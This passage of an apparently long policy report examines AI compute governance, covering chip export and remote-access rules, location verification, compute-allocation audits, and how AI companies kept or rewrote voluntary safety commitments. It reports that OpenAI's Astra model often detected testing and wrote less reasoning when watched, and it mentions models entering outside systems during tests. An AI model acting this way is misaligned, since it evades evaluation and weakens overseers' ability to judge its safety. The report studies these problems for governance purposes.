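At half speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations and ten months to perform 10^25. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to break the limit in MIRI's draft treaty without anyone needing a license under this part of the rule, but it could not realistically reach 10^26 operations that way.

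The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. A data center that later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission, and centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records showing that the data center checked who owns its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies to one data center, or to several that share work as a unit, and not to what one customer may rent worldwide.

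BIS may lack the authority for all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the agency used to tell companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had asked Congress for a law to change this. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. Even Nvidia, which has promised to comply, wants Congress to give the new rule a basis in statute.

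The same rule formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. That rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of some model weights, using a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Export controls now cover the hardware used to train a model but have no special category for the finished model, which fits on a few hard drives.

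### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would list each advanced chip, its owner and its location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Inspectors could compare the list with the chips they found in a data center. Only partial versions exist so far. BIS has licensing records, manufacturers have sales records, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A registry can't show what a chip is doing, and it misses any chip whose owner never registered it.

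Location checks make it harder to lie to a registry. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip answers using a secret key that no other chip has. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometers. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometers away. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The check depends on the cryptographic key that identifies the chip staying inside it.

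Because Nvidia sells to so many data centers, its Fleet Intelligence software is the closest thing to a working verification system. The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about a ninth of the number that the U.S. Commerce Department had approved for China alone.

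TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or exactly how audits will establish a chip's location. The software can confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can collect data from the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without that proof. Even a chip in the right location may be used by a customer in another country, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on rentals.

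### Records and locks on the chip

To detect large training runs, which neither a registry nor a location check would reveal, researchers have proposed chips, or devices attached to them, that keep tamper-resistant records of the chips' work. A developer would declare a training run, the hardware would save occasional samples of the model's weights, and an inspector would repeat a small part of the run to see whether it produced the next sample. This could confirm that the developer had declared the run accurately, but inspectors would still need another way to rule out undeclared work on other chips.

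A lock built into the chip would go further, because it could enforce a cap directly. The chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new digital permit, or it might be unable to join a cluster above a certain size. But locks would have to go into new chips, so the millions that companies already own would be unaffected, and countries that make their own chips could leave the locks out.

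These tools are mostly still research. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper published by MIRI, aims for equipment that rival countries could add quickly to existing data centers, and includes a call for other researchers to find the flaws. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technology isn't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and checking with inspectors and satellites that they stayed off. Verification tools would let them reopen for permitted work, so the cost of a treaty depends heavily on how soon the tools are ready.

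### Three bills in the defense package

Congress is close to passing three bills that would tighten hardware-level controls. Supporters have attached them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3, 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the final package, and Trump has to sign it.

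| Bill | What it would do | Main objection or concession |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring; make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion | Chip companies called tracking untested and possibly infeasible |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern, and restrict remote access to them | David Sacks objected that it would limit the president's freedom to set chip policy |
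| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and impose US controls on their companies if they don't | The final version lets companies service restricted machines with US permission, instead of banning this |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). That version let Congress block a license by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. Accounts of the current text differ. Eastland reports that the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. The White House helped write the provisions on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bills by early November, according to The Korea Times'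 *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The MATCH Act is the most far-reaching measure, because compute stays easy to restrict only while few countries can make advanced chips. As introduced, it gave allies 150 days to adopt similar controls (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). ASML could lose a good deal of revenue, since it expects about 20% of this year's total to come from China.

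Nvidia weakened the industry's technical objection by requiring location software itself, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a Senate hearing about its compliance. Huang has also argued on commercial grounds that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing has advised its companies not to buy the H200, which suggests that it sees the same dependence and wants to end it. Resellers have a more practical complaint. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now had to go through another layer of compliance.

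### Accounting for compute inside a company

Chip controls can't enforce the AI Futures Project's proposal to limit the share of compute that a company uses for capability research, because a company could exceed the limit using chips that it bought legally and keeps where it says they are. Enforcing the limit requires someone to inspect what the company runs on its chips.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI needs this kind of accounting, including plans that don't mention compute. Amodei, for example, wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. To confirm that a company had waited, an auditor would have to establish that none of its chips were running the new model for that purpose, which requires a record of what all of them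 were doing.

Larsen and Dean set out how it could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and who started the job. For research, the log also points to the code and data.
2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, because chips differ in speed. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and the company estimates how much hardware sat idle.
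3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In step 2, a project that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal tried to avoid drawing that line by requiring companies to publish their safety work. Larsen and Dean admit a crisp definition is hard to write. They also count some of the compute used to serve customers as capability research, because a company may train on its customers' conversations. In their example, this adds two percentage points to the 64% of compute that goes to capability research.

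Lifland explains that auditors have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that there are no others. A company could defeat the first check by labeling capability research as something else, and the second by using computing power that doesn't appear in its records. Either could happen without an executive lying, because staff who want more chips have a reason to interpret a vague category generously, and a group of employees might hide a project from their own managers.

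Larsen and Dean don't think the basic four steps could withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. This estimate is their own judgment about a system they have only designed, and it assumes that companies adopt the additional measures and that the measures work. Lifland rates confidence in the general argument as medium, and Larsen and Dean are "not very confident in any given detail" of their own argument.

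Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the limit. Suppose the error is 6% of a company's total compute. Under a cap of 15% on capability research, which Larsen and Dean think would delay an AI-driven surge in AI progress by about a year, a cheating company could reach 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. The stricter rule lets a company with 1 million chips use only 50,000 for anything except serving customers and published safety work. The error would then be 60,000 chips, so the company could more than double its allowance without the auditor noticing.

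Larsen and Dean would start by putting the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial reports or put them under a law with heavier penalties. They expect that executives liable for false figures would check their own companies more closely.

### Smuggled chips and existing stocks

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips past export controls. In one case described by 80,000 Hours, a network replaced the Nvidia labels on advanced chips with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that prosecutors charged three people this year with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth to China. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes another bill, which would pay whistleblowers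 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. The office of the bill's sponsor cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

These figures show that some chips get past the controls, but stricter enforcement has also worked. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of the trade may have moved to other countries, so China's total server imports probably fell by less.

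Chips already in China are harder to deal with. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. That share includes more than a million gaming and design cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026 because the cards fell just under the export limits. Nobody can retroactively license a chip that is already in China, and Chinese owners have no reason to install an American company's tracking software. An international cap would have to account for these chips through inspections that China agreed to.

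### Whether China would overtake the United States

The most common political objection to a cap is that China would keep going. David Sacks has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counts. (As White House AI czar, he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which would shorten the lead he was worried about.)

ChinaTalk takes the objection seriously and concludes that a slower United States would probably keep its lead. Its starting point is an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, including what the rivals rent abroad. On past trends, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth:

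13 months ÷ 4 = 3.25 months

If US companies halved the compute they used for capability research, they would therefore lose a little over three months of that advantage. A tenfold cut would remove almost 11 of the 13 months, if Chinese companies kept using the same share of their own chips for research. ChinaTalk's conclusion is convincing for a moderate limit, but a limit as strict as the 5% example would leave almost no margin.

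If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, which would reduce the loss. The Institute for Progress estimates that they recover about half of the 13 months by distilling American models. The new rule on renting could also reduce the compute available to them. According to The National, Amodei wants to combine rules for US developers with all three chip bills, a block on remote access and a crackdown on distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that its defenses cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

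Export controls make a temporary American slowdown safer, but they may also make a joint limit harder to negotiate. China would have to accept inspections under an agreement led by a country that is trying to deny it chips. The United Nations brief similarly says that compute is contested because some countries already restrict its export. Lifland and colleagues would start with limits in the United States and move to international ones as early as possible.

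### How cheaper training helps a hidden project

A country or company that wanted to evade a cap could try to train a model in secret. The number of chips it would need is:

chips = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds available)

For a run of 10^26 FLOP over one year, on H100s at half speed:

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 6,300 chips

A training run of 10^27 operations would take 63,000 chips, which would be much harder to buy, power and hide than the chips for the smaller run. At an assumed $30,000 each, the smuggling network's $160 million in chips would have been about 5,300 chips, nearly enough for the smaller run. If training efficiency triples each year, training the smaller run's model would take about 2,100 chips a year later and 700 the year after that.

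Anthropic's December disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP worried people who study verification. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called it "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The post discusses Plan A, a longer-term scheme that Larsen and Dean recommend as a possible successor to their own. Under Plan A, developers would publish their advances in algorithms, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a small cluster is enough to use these advances, publishing them helps anyone who is hiding such a cluster. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's designers had thought.

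These conclusions go beyond what the disclosure shows. Anthropic has not said how much compute its strongest models took, and the figures on the forum are guesses. Neither backslashN nor 2001zhaozhao calculated how much shorter a pause would have to be. Vladimir Nesov replied that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities take, which nobody outside the leading companies knows.

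A hidden project would need compute for experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run. But it could skip many of those experiments by copying published methods, so a cap would become harder to enforce each year if algorithms could spread freely.

### Privacy, trade secrets and power over the chips

The records that make cheating harder also contain much private information. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, the log would identify the account behind each customer request and keep a transcript, unless the customer had a no-retention agreement with the company. Auditors would need access to at least a sample of these records. The exemption protects hospitals, law firms and others with such agreements, but leaves auditors less evidence of what their compute was used for.

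The research log could also expose company secrets, because it would lead an auditor to the code and data behind unreleased models, which a rival or a foreign intelligence service would pay a lot for. Published totals are less sensitive, though competitors would infer from a sudden rise in capability research that something important was under way. The problem is worse between rival countries, since each would suspect inspectors of spying. The draft of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore makes privacy a design requirement, so that a country could prove it was following the rules without showing its models to the other side.

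Location software already gives some power to the company that runs it. The program on each server can only read data, and its code is public, but it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. One American company, which answers to the US government, would then know where much of the world's AI hardware is. A lock that kept chips from running without a permit would give far more power to whoever issued the permits, because they could shut down an opponent's data centers, or an ally's during a trade dispute.

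Recent enforcement gives reason to worry about how officials would use such powers. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, report that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only on November 23, 2026, after the case had become a national scandal.

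Compute accounting concentrates less power than a chip lock. The auditor would be independent of both the company and the government, the public would see only totals and a few project descriptions, and nobody would gain the ability to turn off a chip. But accounting would need the company to keep cooperating, while a lock would work even if the chip's owner refused to cooperate.

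## Do companies keep voluntary promises when they are costly?

Since 2023, AI companies have kept many of the voluntary promises that were easy to keep and rewritten some of the harder ones. Publishing a new model's benchmark scores is easy because it is good advertising, and most companies would do it anyway. Stopping training until safeguards are ready is harder because a company could lose its lead. AI company employees who signed a July 2026 letter on pacing, reproduced by thezvi, wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the technology.

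### An audit of the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 signatories, they then looked for evidence in documents the company itself had released by the end of 2024. A company earned one point for an indicator if the evidence was sufficient and none otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the disagreements, many of which arose because the commitments are vague.

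OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53%. Results for individual indicators varied much more:

| What the companies promised | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | 16 |
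| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of a model | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitment lists | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly.

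Model weight security had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the top three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each earned two of the three points. (One passage in the published paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the average for all 16 companies can't exceed 21% if only five scored anything and none scored above 66.7%.) Marking AI-made content had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no audio or images, so they had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%.

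### What public evidence can and cannot show

A zero in this audit means the researchers found too little public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its weights well, publish nothing about how it does so, and score zero on security.

Companies also have a good reason to say little about security, because describing their defenses in detail would help a thief. They can still disclose some measures. Anthropic has confirmed that it has an insider risk program, and OpenAI and Microsoft have described secure research environments with access controls. Several of the other signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence about how safe the weights are, though it is good evidence that outsiders cannot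 check the security promise.

The scoring can also give companies too much credit. Wang and colleagues awarded a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also doesn't show that the company acted because of its promise. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fit the commitments better.

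The two groups made essentially the same eight commitments, and Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) describes the September promises as mirroring those of July. But the White House changed which models they covered. The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, while the September ones applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

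A September signatory far behind the frontier therefore had to test each new best model, while a July signatory in the same position might not have had to. The audit judged every company by its flagship model, whichever clause it had signed. Some July signatories may therefore have lost points for things they had not strictly promised, which makes the September group's lower scores look slightly worse.

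Companies' own progress reports did little to show whether they had kept their commitments. Meta counted its public reports on its models as information sharing, though a separate commitment already covered public reporting. Salesforce cited a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show compliance and that companies publish it, for example six months after signing.

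They took their approach partly from other technology sectors, where the organization Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecommunications and internet companies on users' rights since 2015. A study that drew partly on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups found that the scores in the 2018 index gave social movements useful and newsworthy information. Such scores can put public pressure on companies, but they depend on what the companies disclose.

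### What journalists found

Journalists could use interviews and leaks, which the audit excluded. On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

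Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined how the companies had kept their promises. They had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws in their AI systems, but OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models, and programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the testing commitment specifically mentions this risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

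The most serious allegation was about GPT-4o. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Transformer, OpenAI rushed the model's internal safety tests through in one week, and a whistleblower claimed that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still earned every red-teaming point in the audit. The commitment requires testing but sets no minimum duration, so a company under pressure to launch can comply and still test badly.

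### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their promises

Company safety frameworks contain more expensive promises, such as delaying a model. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended frameworks as early drafts that companies should try out and improve, much as they do with new products. He suggested that critics focus less on a framework's lack of rigor and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions it has listed. By that standard, a company can revise its framework without breaking a promise, but its reason for the revision matters.

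OpenAI's 2023 framework did not let the company relax its requirements in response to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing this if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, reasoning that strict requirements would then achieve little. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, treats the clause as competitive pressure written into a company's own rules.

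Anthropic made a bigger change on February 24, 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, which required Anthropic to pause training of stronger models if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Version 3.0 removed that requirement and left the decision to pause to the company's leaders. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) quotes Anthropic's new reasoning, that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe".

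Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) emphasized what it had learned in more than two years of using the policy and promised to be more transparent about its decisions.

Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead, but this was equally true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. Karnofsky's defense doesn't fit this revision well, because the reasons Anthropic gave Business Insider were about its rivals and the government, not a better understanding of the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the old policy with strengthening Anthropic's safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind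 to write frameworks, but adds that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

People also disagree about how firm the promise was. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. But Anthropic could always amend the policy, and anyone who had relied on those assurances could not enforce them.

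Both companies now consider their rivals' behavior when deciding how much safety to require. The technology blog Tech Trenches describes a third example, Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. A conditional promise is rational for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but no company will slow down if each waits for the others.

### Astra and the room for judgment

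A company can also keep a costly promise in part. When OpenAI found that its Astra model might be able to attack well-defended systems, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, which Rodriguez calls expensive and admirable. Safety testers then found that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

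OpenAI's framework lacks a standard for Critical safeguards, so the release did not clearly violate it. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of training to comply with the framework, but the framework did not require it to wait longer when the evidence was inconclusive.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a model. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that pretraining of the company's next generation of models would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if the work was not going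 well enough by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improves. It is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards work, following dozens who moved earlier. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

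Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission (Amodei). His main example is Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to proceed. It also kept releasing products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, ten days before it listed its shares.

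Tech Trenches found some outside evidence for the delay, though. In a share prospectus filed publicly on October 26, Anthropic told investors it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. The prospectus presented the decision as a business risk, and the public heard of it as a safety measure a month later. Because a false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

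Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings about AI tend to come within days of a product launch or financing event, but concedes that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. The pattern is weak evidence of that, because the company had so many launches and financing events in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen near one. Anthropic's share price doesn't show what the delay cost. The shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

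The 14-day wait is harder to check than the training delay. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Because safety and capability research overlap, the exemption could cover a lot of work. In his essay, Amodei does not commit Anthropic to having anyone verify the wait or to publishing a record of how it used a new model during the 14 days. Larsen and Dean's proposed log of every job on a company's chips would help if it also recorded which model each job used.

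### How much time the delays buy

A delay can be expensive for a company and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, and it will be able to use the results when pretraining starts.

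The waiting period would matter more if companies kept to it as AI took over more of the research. Lifland published estimates for two lengths of wait, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
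|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain. The project also favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, which gives it a reason to be dissatisfied with smaller steps. But even if the real delays were twice as long as estimated, they would fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay.

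These forecasts also leave out part of the benefit. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and every week that a thief can't steal a model's weights has some value, regardless of when the next model arrives. The delay is good evidence that the company will sometimes give something up for safety, but it doesn't show that promises bind companies, because by then Anthropic had no promise requiring it to stop.

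### Evaluators inside the company

If outsiders can't check whether a company waited, evaluators inside the company could. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal records could confirm when pretraining started and judge whether a project during the 14-day wait was really safety research.

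Anthropic has agreed to give six METR employees this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under its terms, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

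METR had four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks before its November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That reason is plausible, but the redaction means readers have to trust METR's judgment of data they can't see.

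Critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. An AI company can let an evaluator's access lapse, unlike a bank, which cannot turn away a government examiner who finds problems. thezvi thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect even if they mean well. Anthropic's embedded evaluator arrangement therefore depends on another voluntary promise, although breaking this one would be more visible because METR's staff could tell the public if they lost access.

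### Penalties for broken public statements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat broken promises as deception. This power works best against a company that claims to be doing something it isn't, such as waiting 14 days before using a new model when it is already using it. It does little against a company that openly changes its promise. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, for example, customers could no longer reasonably believe that it was still promising to pause.

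The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order first, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order from that settlement. A seven-year process is too slow for frontier AI.

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of the training delay than Amodei's essay, because securities law applies to what a listed company tells investors. But that law protects investors, and Anthropic's warning to them that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue doesn't oblige it to take those measures.

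### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

State laws that require large developers to follow their published frameworks may not cover promises that a company makes in a separate document, as OpenAI does. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another in practice. A state could prevent this by requiring companies to submit every safety policy they cite publicly.

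Even then, the company could revise its framework. California's law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic removed its promise to pause. If the old policy had been its framework under that law, Anthropic could still have made the change by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. These laws prevent a company from quietly ignoring a promise, but not from withdrawing it. To prevent that, a legislature would have to set a minimum standard itself, such as the waiting period Amodei proposes.

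Companies' lobbying may also affect how long the state laws last. Tech Trenches describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October 2026. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these rules included parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would update the draft's language. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that any federal law should primarily set a minimum, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

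### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so several companies might agree to slow down together. But American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a joint delay of new products could be such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support (The Indian Express).

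On September 18, less than a week after his essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

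The subscribers will need more than similar public statements to show the courts that the companies actually agreed, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently. Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept releasing new models since September, which makes an agreement to slow down less plausible. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to object to the specific promises that would do the most good, such as agreeing not to train larger models before a set date, because these carry much more legal risk than a vague statement of support for safety.

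In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Guidance could protect talks about testing methods or security, though companies would probably still hesitate to agree on how fast to build new models. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing a waiting period on every frontier developer, because the companies would then not need an agreement with each other to wait.

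## Which risks each approach reaches: five cases

The table below compares five cases on four questions. The cases are (1) the summer 2026 incidents in which AI models entered outside systems during tests, (2) the rise that autumn in cyberattacks using cheap open-weight models, (3) companies' use of unreleased models to speed up AI research, (4) capable models from developers that have signed no commitments or work abroad, and (5) small models built for biology. Answers marked "judgment" are inferences from the laws and company documents, and a reasonable reader could disagree with them.

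| Case | Would a compute threshold have applied? | Would a cap or hardware control have prevented it? | Would a voluntary framework have covered it? | What was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
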